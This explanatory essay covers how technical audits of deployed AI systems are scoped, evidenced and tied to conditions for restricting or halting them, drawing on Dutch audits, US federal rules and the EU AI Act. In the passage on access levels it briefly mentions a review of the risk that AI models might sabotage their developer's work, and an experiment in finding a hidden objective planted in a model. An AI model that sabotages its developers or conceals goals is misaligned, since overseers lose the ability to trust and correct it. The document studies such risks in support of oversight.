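# Technical audits of deployed AI systems: how they are structured and when they stop a system

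## What a technical audit of a deployed AI system is

A technical audit of a deployed AI system examines a system already in use against stated criteria. The auditors use evidence to reach a verdict on whether the system may keep running, may run with limits, or must stop, and they report it. A criterion is a requirement worded so that the system either meets it or doesn't. Evidence is anything that supports or contradicts a claim that the system meets a criterion, such as records, test results, observations and interviews. For each criterion, the auditor records a finding, which gives the result, the evidence behind it and the severity of any failure. Verdicts can take effect quickly, as in February 2026, when the Dutch probation service paused OxRec, an algorithm for estimating the risk of reoffending, after an audit.

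Writers on AI disagree about what counts as an "audit". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled understanding of an "algorithmic audit", and noted that a law using the word may mean a company's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent outsiders. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes an audit as a way to learn how a system works without direct access to its internals, by probing it and measuring its outputs. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires the auditor to have formal access, and treats probing from outside as useful for exposing faults but not as an audit in the conventional sense. Access matters a great deal when deciding whether to stop a system, because an auditor who sees only outputs can show that something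 is wrong but will struggle to establish which model version produced them or whether staff could have switched the system off.

The meaning of "technical" also varies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) uses "technical audit" for an examination of a system's inputs or outputs, and "compliance audit" for a check on whether the development team followed required processes. A decision on whether a deployed system may keep running has to draw on both kinds of audit.

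### Origins

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), a UK government post, traced one use of "audit" to the checking of financial statements for error and fraud, and the other to research on discrimination. In that research, a tester submits two equally good résumés, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and observes the results. Raji, Smart and colleagues recount in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that automated accounting systems appeared in the 1950s, and that auditors at first kept working by hand "around the computer". In the 1970s, a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed American companies to build controls into those systems, so auditors had to examine the systems themselves. Raji and colleagues adapted internal auditing to AI in five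 stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. A company's own staff do this audit before launch, and the company may abandon the product as a result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* instead models its "criterion audit" on external financial auditing. An independent auditor scopes the system, reviews the documents that the company submits, verifies them, publishes a result for each criterion and issues a certificate showing a pass or a fail.

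The framework's worked example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. One resulting criterion requires the company to disclose how each disfavoured group's selection rate compares with that of the favoured group. Another requires someone in the company to be accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes. An auditor can answer yes or no to each.

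Even good evidence may not settle whether an AI system is acceptable if the parties have not agreed on the criteria. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in false positives, people the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer, relying on the same underlying data, answered that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score carries the same risk in every group.

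### An invented example

In a fictional example, an employer receives 10,000 job applications a month. A model built and supplied by a software company scores each application, selects 2,000 applicants for interview and rejects the other 8,000. The employer's recruiters can reverse a rejection, but they are not required to review any.

Real employers face rules on tools of this kind. New York City's law took effect in July 2023. The EU's AI Act treats AI used in employment as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. These obligations now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

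### Four activities that resemble an audit

A benchmark evaluation measures a model on a fixed set of cases or against a preset target. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* calls this performance testing. The software company might run its model on 5,000 old applications that recruiters had already judged, and report that the model matched the recruiters' decisions 90% of the time. An auditor can use that figure as evidence, but it doesn't show whether the old applications resemble this month's, or whether 90% is good enough for a system that turns away 8,000 people. Developers can also tune a product to a known test, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a warning.

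Continuous monitoring collects measurements while the system runs. The employer might have a dashboard that counts each day's passes and sends an alert when their share falls outside 15% to 25%. An alert could prompt an audit, and an auditor would check that the dashboard works and that somebody reads the alerts. The boundary between monitoring and auditing is disputed. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to become continuous statistical monitoring of whether the system violates set constraints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining deep periodic reviews of the things that change slowly, extra reviews after a major change or incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. The combined plan is more convincing because a dashboard covers only what somebody chose to log. Recruiters could stop reading rejected applications, for example, without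 the dashboard showing it.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines an impact assessment as an attempt to anticipate a system's wider effects on, for instance, equality, human rights or data protection. Before buying the model, the employer might list the people who could lose out, such as parents returning from a career break or applicants writing in a second language, and rank the risks. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* distinguishes audits from open-ended exercises like this one because an audit has to reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that others can act on. An audit can still use an impact assessment. Raji and colleagues include a social impact assessment among the documents of their scoping stage, and the worry about career breaks could become a criterion that an auditor tests.

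A certificate is a document attesting that a system met a standard. Suppose the software company holds a certificate, issued in March, for version 3 of its model, and the employer now runs version 4. The certificate may well have resulted from an audit, since ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists the certification audit as a type of third-party audit. But it covers only what the certifier examined at the time, and not the employer's settings, its recruiters or the newer version.

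### Why a deployed system needs its own audit

Other things besides the model version can change after release. Applicants may start writing their applications with AI assistants, so their text no longer resembles the text the model was trained on. This is drift, a change after deployment in the inputs or in how they relate to the right output. The employer may adopt a new online form that omits the field for professional qualifications. Recruiters who reread rejections in the first weeks may come to trust the scores and stop rereading. Another department may begin using the scores to decide promotions, although nobody tested them for that purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues describe real-world versions of these problems, including users who adapt to a system's outputs and failures in the surrounding data pipeline while the model works as designed. A test before release can catch some of these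 problems, but it cannot reproduce the conditions of a year of use.

The same changes also make an audit's conclusions outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. They propose attaching to each finding the assumptions it rests on, and withdrawing the finding automatically when a key assumption fails. For the hiring model, the verdict would apply only to version 4, the current application form and the months of applications the auditor examined.

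Raji and colleagues object to waiting until a system is in use, because by then it may already have harmed people. That is a good reason to audit earlier as well, but the later audit is still needed because auditors can examine the system's actual behaviour only after deployment. Finding a fault this late does narrow the choices. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections to a deployed model must be made under time pressure that rules out retraining it in full. The employer may therefore have to restrict or halt the model while the software company works on a repair.

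### The parties

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who build or supply an AI system, from deployers, who use it in their own work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as developers and users. The table also includes the people who examine the system, and its entries on auditors' and regulators' access follow Vadlamani and colleagues.

| Party | In the invented example | Usual access |
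|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software company | The model, its training data and its update history |
| Deployer | The employer | Applications, settings and recruiters' decisions; seldom the model's internals |
| Internal auditor | An audit team inside either company | Full, within its own company |
| Outside auditor | An independent audit firm | Partial: documents and controlled tests |
| Regulator | A public authority that enforces employment or AI law | Partial or full |

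Because the two companies hold different evidence, an auditor with access only to the employer may never see the training data, and one with access only to the software company may never learn what recruiters do with the scores. The employer could also audit the software company directly. ISO classes this as a second-party audit, since the employer is neither checking itself nor a neutral outsider.

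Internal auditors can see more of a system than external auditors can, but outsiders trust their findings less. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes this distrust partly to companies rarely sharing the results. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) prefers "evaluation" or "assurance" to "audit" when the team that makes the product does the checking. It also stresses that audits produce information that others must act on. An audit firm that finds the hiring model unfit cannot normally switch it off. The employer can do that, the software company can withdraw the model, and a regulator may be able to order a halt where the law gives it that power.

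### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can apply the same criteria to the same system and offer very different degrees of confidence. Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance, as defined in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. The two levels differ in how much "engagement risk" the auditor accepts, meaning the risk of reaching an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion, such as "the model met the criteria in September, in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, such as "nothing came to our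 attention to suggest that the model failed the criteria in September."

An auditor giving limited assurance may do less work than in a fuller audit, relying mostly on interviews and broad comparisons, perhaps using quarterly totals instead of monthly ones, and examining fewer items. The criteria cannot be looser, though. Under the IAASB standard, criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other.

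Suppose that 2% of the month's 10,000 screening decisions break a criterion. If the auditor checks *n* decisions at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 checks and about 0.2% for 300. The audit can also go wrong if the employer hands over an incomplete log or the auditor misjudges a decision. The IAASB treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgment that auditors cannot ordinarily express as a number. Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

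Brundage and colleagues have extended the idea to four levels for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. At the lowest level, also called limited assurance, an audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor accepts most of what the company says. An audit at the next level takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible. The scale excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, so it does not apply directly to the employer. Their warning that an audit at the lowest level cannot detect intentional concealment still applies.

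Limited assurance is usually a weaker basis for keeping a system running than for stopping it. If nothing came to the auditor's attention in 50 checks, that gives little support for letting the model reject another 8,000 people next month. But if the auditor finds a well-documented breach in one of those checks, and the criterion breached is serious enough to require a halt, the employer does not need the other 250 checks before acting.

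## Setting the scope and dividing the system into domains

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what the system includes. In the invented example, the employer might ask for an audit of "the model", meaning version 4 as the software company delivered it. But whether an applicant gets an interview also depends on the online form, the software that passes its answers to the model, the setting that selects the top 2,000 scores, and the recruiter who may take a second look. A fault in any of these can keep a suitable applicant from getting an interview.

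*Checklist for AI Auditing*, written by Galdon Clavell for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposes a system map with three layers. The first layer is the model, meaning the trained algorithm. The second is the system, meaning the whole technology around the model, including data pipelines and the user interface. The third is the process, which runs from the moment a case enters the workflow to the decision and what people do with it. The auditor drafts the map from the available documents, and the development team completes and confirms it.

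In the hiring example, the system layer adds the form, the data feed, the selection setting and the recruiters' screen to version 4 of the model. The process begins when an applicant submits the form and ends with an invitation or a rejection. The auditor could leave out the interviews as long as the interviewers never see the scores. If another department uses the scores for promotions, the auditor has to include that use or record it as excluded, because readers may otherwise assume the verdict covers it.

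*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), lists seven questions for auditors to answer first, which help set the scope of the audit. They cover the algorithm's name, the work process it serves, its technology, its data sources, whether it uses personal data, whether it learns over time, and whether it advises people or acts without them. The answers determine which later questions apply. The hiring model rejects people without requiring human review, so the questions about automated decisions apply to it.

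The audit's scope must also include work that the employer has bought from others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has auditors confirm that an organisation using other companies' AI does not rely solely on its providers' audits, and that independent assessments also cover its own settings.

The scope of an audit usually excludes the question of whether the system should exist at all. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system, so the method doesn't prompt anyone to ask this. The checklist does include a question about whether the organisation compared the AI with other options, but an employer could answer it well and still have a model that nobody needed.

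### Choosing the domains

A domain is one part of the audit, such as security or human control, with its own questions and evidence. Dividing the work this way lets specialists examine the areas they know, and it stops a good result in one domain from hiding a failure in another.

Existing frameworks divide the subject in different ways. The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its framework in 2021 because the government lacked a set of basic requirements for algorithms, according to its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, sorts material from three workshops and 87 papers into six categories of monitoring. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the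 work into three levels. The EU AI Act and Australia's technical standard for government AI set system requirements that an auditor can turn into criteria.

| Framework | Division of the work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Governance and accountability; model and data; privacy; IT general controls. Ethics runs through all four | A separate domain for human control; a rule on when to halt a failing algorithm |
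| NIST categories, from Rao and colleagues | Functionality; operations; human factors; security; compliance; large-scale impacts | Pass marks; a category for who makes decisions about the system and answers for them |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | Risk management; data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; information for deployers; human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Most duties of deployers, and the rules on suspension and withdrawal, which are in other articles |
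| Australia's technical standard | Eight stages from design to decommissioning, plus practices for the whole life of the system | Numerical thresholds; only 18 of its 148 criteria belong to the monitoring stage |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Control areas, including audit and assurance, and application and interface security | Older kinds of scoring model, since the guidelines address generative AI |
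| Gomez and colleagues | Model; system; governance | A level for discrimination or privacy, since the focus is catastrophic risk at frontier developers |

An auditor would find many faults under any of these schemes. If somebody changed the hiring model's selection setting without recording the change, an auditor would file the problem under IT general controls in the Dutch framework, under record-keeping in the AI Act and under the system level in the scheme from Gomez and colleagues. The choice of scheme matters more for faults that have no obvious place. If recruiters stop rereading rejections, the problem fits directly under NIST's human factors and the AI Act's human oversight. An auditor using the three levels could easily miss it, because the model, the servers and the management committee might all be in order.

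Gomez and colleagues argue for combining their levels because each one misses something. Tests of a model can show what it will do but not whether a thief could copy it. An audit of the surrounding system can show whether staff would notice attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. A governance audit is cheap and its findings stay valid for longer, but it may not reveal that the controls a well-run committee supervises don't work.

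The six NIST categories are a good checklist for a deployed system, but they are categories of monitoring. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied them, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. Vadlamani and colleagues recast the categories as types of audit, but an auditor who uses them still has to write criteria that a system can pass or fail.

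The hiring model can be divided into five domains: versions and data, performance and bias, security, human control, and monitoring and day-to-day operation. Privacy belongs with data. Every domain needs a criterion for responsibility, much as the Dutch framework treats ethics, because different people must act on a data leak and on a biased score. The auditor would record the model's effect on the wider job market as out of scope. Rao and colleagues similarly limit their work to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly.

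### Setting the depth by risk

The auditor can't examine every domain in equal depth. Depth means how many cases the auditor checks, how far back they review records, and whether an interview is enough or they must run a test. How deeply they examine a domain depends on how badly a failure there could hurt people, how many it could reach, how likely it is, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

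Suppose the audit team has 60 working days. It might give 18 to performance and bias, because an error there could affect any of 8,000 rejected applicants a month, most of whom would never learn of it. Human control might get 14, because only a recruiter's second look could catch a wrongful rejection before it goes out. That leaves 12 for versions and data, 10 for security and 6 for monitoring. The team should be ready to move days between domains as it learns more. Some work is necessary however low the risk seems. For example, the auditor has to establish which version is running to know which version the other results apply to.

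Risk also affects how often to repeat an audit. Gomez and colleagues describe an internal-audit practice in which auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. They also find that conclusions about models go out of date fastest and conclusions about governance slowest. A yearly review could therefore be enough for the employer's list of responsibilities but far too infrequent for a model that the software company updates every quarter.

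The auditor should not simply adopt an organisation's own risk rating. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 433 AI systems that 70 government organisations reported using or having used. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and the Court concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. If the organisation's rating determines how deeply the auditor examines a system, the same incentive leads to a shallower audit.

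### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In May 2022 the Court of Audit published the results of applying its framework to nine algorithms used across the Dutch government. It had looked for algorithms with a large impact on citizens or businesses and for those it thought most likely to be misused. It also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques, from decision trees to image recognition. The Court warned that a sample chosen this way could not support conclusions about government as a whole.

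All nine algorithms had to be in current use, which ruled out two early candidates. One was a model for selecting benefit applications for manual checks. The benefits department had stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not meet privacy law, and the Dutch data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain, risk by risk, what it had done to limit the risk, and to provide supporting documents. At least two auditors assessed each answer, then reassessed it after the organisation had a chance to respond. They rated each control effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the remaining risk low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element.

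The three that passed were all technically simple. They matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, checked data on welfare payments, and helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive.

Six failed. For the algorithms that handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, the main trouble was IT management. The organisations could not show, for example, that only the right staff could see the data or change the algorithm. The other three had problems on several counts:

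- The police used a system to forecast where and when crime was likely. They did not check it for bias, although it learned from historical data that might reflect heavier policing of some neighbourhoods. They had also collected data on nationality that the calculations did not use.
- The migration directorate used a search tool to find out whether a foreign national was already registered. It had outsourced the tool without adequate agreements on who was responsible for what.
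- The identity data office used software to judge the quality of passport photographs. Its contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still did its job, or which variables it used.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) did not find that any of the six algorithms discriminated, but it wrote that it could not rule out bias because most of the organisations had not looked for it. That is a fair reading of evidence that came mainly from documents and conversations, but it left ministers with a difficult decision. The auditors had used the framework to establish that the controls were inadequate, but it contained no rule on whether such an algorithm should keep running.

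The state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms. Their answers satisfied her, and the algorithms stayed in use while the organisations worked on the shortcomings. One argument for this was the Court's point that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks, such as more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse. But the officers worked for the departments under examination, and nobody had agreed beforehand what result would justify a halt.

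The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. In October 2022 ministers defended both in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament. The justice minister noted that the Court had rated 23 of the police's measures fully effective, and wrote that the police had taken most of the remaining measures but had not documented them well enough. The state secretary for migration questioned why a simple search tool should count as high-risk, but promised an impact analysis. In 2023 the central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, published a separate framework for examining algorithms.

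### Kinds of evidence and their strength

The police's reply raises a general problem. An undocumented control may still work, but an auditor has no good way of confirming that it worked last March. The auditor should therefore report that the organisation has not shown the control to be effective, rather than that the control failed. The distinction matters when deciding whether to stop a system, because missing documentation and a proven failure call for different remedies.

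Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors may use into four types. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports and the designs of controls. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and the company's internal tests. Technical information comes from logs, code and model evaluations. Evidence tends to be more persuasive when it is closer to what the system did and when the auditor depends less on the organisation to select it.

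One criterion for the hiring model is that only two named managers can change the setting that selects the top 2,000 scores. Several pieces of evidence relate to this criterion, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The employer's access policy | The employer intended to restrict the setting |
| An interview with one of the managers | That manager knows the rule and describes following it |
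| A list of accounts that the auditor exports from the system | Who could change the setting on that day |
| A log of all changes over six months, compared with the approvals | Who did change it, if the log is complete |
| The auditor's own attempt to change it from a recruiter's account | Whether the system blocks that account now |

No single row is enough. The attempt from a recruiter's account is strong evidence, but only about one account on one day. The log covers six months and depends on the employer having recorded everything.

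The table also separates two judgements about each control: whether it is well designed, meaning it would prevent the problem if people followed it, and whether it works in use, meaning people did follow it throughout the audit period. Suppose the employer requires a second manager to approve every change to the setting. The design is sensible, but the log lists 24 changes in six months, 3 of them without approval. An auditor who read only the policy would have passed the control, and one who traced a single change picked at random would have had a 21 in 24 chance of finding it properly approved.

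Gomez and colleagues give the example of the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. The company had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but staff left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

The absence of error messages is also weak evidence that an algorithm is working, though the Court of Audit found that organisations processing large volumes of data often took it as proof. Its auditors looked instead for a comparison of inputs with outputs. For the hiring model, 10,000 applications should produce 10,000 outcomes. If the employer can account for only 9,960, 40 people have dropped out without a score or a rejection, and perhaps without any error message.

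### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

The auditor's level of access limits which of these kinds of evidence they can obtain. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some documents, logs or controlled tests. White-box access extends to the model's internals, code and training data.

Black-box testing can prove that a fault exists. The auditor could run the paired-résumé test from discrimination research on 500 recent applications chosen at random, changing only the name. If an outcome changes, the name caused the change, regardless of what the software company has written about fairness. If no outcome changes in any of the 500 pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar pairs would show a change. This result covers only changes of name and only the model in use on the day of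 the test. The auditor also can't tell from outside why a score changed.

Grey-box access lets the auditor connect the system's behaviour to the company's records. The auditor can match a score to a version in the log, check who approved that version and test whether a control worked over several months. But the company chooses what to show. Gomez and colleagues describe a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but if an answer is false, the reviewer may have no way to find out.

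White-box access lets the auditor look for causes. With the training data, an auditor could check whether past recruiters had favoured certain universities and whether the model had learned to do the same. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to uncover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

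Full access to a model doesn't show auditors what happens outside it. The Court of Audit could inspect most of the nine models and explain broadly how they worked, but it could not rule out bias because that would have required comparing outcomes between groups of people.

An auditor who lacks the access needed to assess a criterion should record it as undetermined. Marking it as met would reward secrecy, and the evidence would not support marking it as failed. For example, in the October 2022 answers, the government explained that the passport-photo software checked the size and position of the head, and that an official made the final decision. This may well be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the software rejects some groups' photographs more often than others', and the identity data office had no contractual means of finding out.

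Buyers should therefore secure access before the purchase. The Court recommended that government bodies record agreements about an algorithm when they buy or outsource it, and the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that vendor contracts state the audit requirements. If the employer's contract with the software company has no such clause, an auditor can test the hiring model from outside and examine the employer's own records, but may have to leave every criterion about the training data undetermined.

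## Writing the conditions for approval, restriction and halt

When the Dutch government kept using six algorithms that had failed an audit in 2022, it had no rule connecting the auditors' findings to a decision about use. A stop condition is such a rule. It is set before testing and specifies the result that means the deployer must restrict or halt a system. Restricting a system means continuing to use it within limits, such as fewer users, fewer functions or human review of each output. Halting it means taking it out of use, temporarily or permanently.

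### The parts of a stop condition

Suppose the employer's first draft reads "we will stop using the model if it rejects too many good candidates". Everyone could agree to that and still spend months disputing whether it had happened. A condition clear enough to prevent this dispute has seven parts.

| Part | In the hiring example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects | The two companies calculate different rates |
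| Limit | At most 5% | People judge the result by how much they like the model |
| Time window | The three full months before the audit | One good month hides two bad ones |
| Evidence | A random sample of applications, which two recruiters reread without seeing the scores | The software company offers its own benchmark instead |
| Action | Halt, or human review of every rejection | Managers set up a working group |
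| Person with authority | The head of recruitment, or a named deputy | Each manager waits for another |
| Restart condition | A repaired version passes the same test on new applications | The model comes back once attention has moved on |

The measure needs the most care, because "5% wrongful rejections" could mean 5% of qualified applicants or 5% of all rejections. An applicant is qualified if both recruiters would offer an interview, with a third recruiter settling disagreements. Suppose 1,500 of a month's 10,000 applicants are qualified. Under the first reading, the model may reject 75 of them. Under the second, it may reject 400, more than a quarter of those qualified, because it rejects 8,000 people in total.

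The limit also has to be achievable. The model selects 2,000 people a month. If 2,500 qualified people applied in a busy month, it would have to reject at least 500 of them, or 20%, however good its scores were. The condition would still apply, but the employer would have to meet it by sending more invitations, because repairing the model would not help.

The 5% figure is a judgement, but the employer can make it less arbitrary by measuring how many qualified applicants recruiters missed when they worked by hand. If they missed 8%, then 5% is an improvement. If they missed 2%, the employer is proposing to accept more than twice as many errors in exchange for speed, and should say so.

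The person with authority to act also needs the means to do so. If only the software company can switch the model off, the head of recruitment has to ask the company to do it.

### Why the conditions come before the tests

After seeing the results, people can choose the measure that supports their position, as both sides could in the COMPAS dispute. If the courts had chosen a standard of fairness before anyone examined the data, the analysis could at least have produced a pass or a fail.

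The people who order a halt also have to deal with its consequences, which in the hiring example means finding staff to read 10,000 applications a month. They can weigh this more calmly in advance, when they don't yet know whether a halt will be needed. The auditor also needs to know the limit being tested before deciding how many applications to sample.

Conditions written in advance can miss problems. For example, the auditor might discover that the model rejects everyone who applies from a phone, which no condition covers. So the employer and the auditor should be free to add or tighten a condition during the audit, as long as they record the date and the reason. They should wait until the next audit to loosen one, unless the original contained a plain mistake.

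### Four kinds of condition

The 5% limit is a numeric condition. The auditor sees only a sample, so the employer needs a rule for results close to the limit.

A system can fail a condition about mandatory controls without having harmed anybody. For example, it may be that no recruiter knows how to switch the model off, but nobody has yet needed to. Restriction often makes sense in such cases, because a temporary substitute, such as having a recruiter approve each rejection, can provide much of the missing protection until somebody fixes the control.

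No substitute measure can satisfy a legal prohibition. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data, apart from medical and safety uses. If the department that uses the scores for promotions also bought a feature that inferred employees' moods from their voices, the employer would have to switch that feature off, however accurate it was.

An incident trigger takes effect when a particular event occurs, without waiting for a scheduled test. If the model rejects every applicant from one town in a single day, the employer should halt it that day and investigate afterwards. Suspicion has to be enough to justify a halt, because the model would keep rejecting applicants while the employer waited for proof. Some halts will be false alarms, so the condition should also state who investigates and how quickly.

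Public rules on stopping AI systems consist mostly of mandatory controls, prohibitions and triggers. They contain very few numbers.

### The US federal rule on missing controls

The clearest public rule of the mandatory-control kind applies to American federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued it in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It exempts intelligence agencies from these practices and does not cover AI used as part of national security systems. Everyone else had 365 days to document seven minimum practices:

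- testing before deployment, from the outside if the agency can't get at the code, model or data
- an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer within the agency examines and a named person signs to accept the risk
- monitoring for poor performance and harm during use
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- timely human review and a chance to appeal for people affected, where appropriate
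- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This narrow wording is useful because the agency can switch off the AI and keep the rest of the computer system running.

The memo includes most of the seven parts. It specifies the controls, the deadline and the action, and makes compliance the condition for restarting. It sets no performance limit. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. An agency could therefore complete all seven practices for a system that makes many mistakes.

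The memo also has two exceptions. One exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks that certification centrally. People must be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so the certifying official largely decides what counts as limited. The IRS, the federal tax agency, gives one senior role the power both to certify high-impact pilots and to overrule colleagues who decide that a use is not high-impact.

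The other option is for the chief AI officer to waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency has to publish a summary.

#### What agencies did at the deadline

The deadline fell on 3 April 2026. Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to pre-deployment, and reported on the required practices for the 90 it kept in use.

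The Department of Energy instead reclassified two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, from high-impact to not high-impact, which removed the duty to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use still hadn't met all the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither answered nor posted an update.

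FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. It describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy didn't even class as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers when they could reclassify a system or miss the deadline. The reclassifications may have been correct, since an office assistant's output is seldom a principal basis for a decision. But an agency that wants to keep a system also decides how to classify it, so it has an incentive to avoid the high-impact label. The Netherlands Court of Audit noticed the same incentive in Dutch risk ratings.

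Later audits give more reason for doubt. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general called for better classification of them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The same month, the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported on five IRS uses. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) says that four of the five had no testing documentation, although staff said in interviews that they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its existing high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Under the memo, it should have switched off any of those uses that lacked an assessment in April, but it apparently left them running.

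So the rule led agencies to stop some systems, which the Dutch framework did not do in 2022. It worked where an agency was willing to report its own failures. Anyone counting the halts will also need to keep old records, because under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) agencies report a retired use in one more annual inventory and may then omit it.

#### When résumé screening counts as high-impact

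In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how the memo applies to recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats résumé screening as presumptively high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if an official reviews the application itself and justifies the decision from that record. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without doing so, the use is high-impact regardless of the official procedure.

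If the invented employer were a federal agency rather than a private company, its model would be high-impact, because it rejects 8,000 people a month without requiring a recruiter to look at them. Requiring a review of each application would take the model out of that category, but only for as long as recruiters actually read the applications. OPM's template for recording whether a system is high-impact calls for a new decision if an audit shows that the review controls are not working as documented. An auditor who finds that recruiters have stopped reading could therefore restore the duty to comply or discontinue.

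### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider, the deployer and the national market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale) have duties or powers to stop an AI system.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they must do | Applies to a hiring tool from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | When designing the system | Let human overseers interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state | 2 December 2027 |
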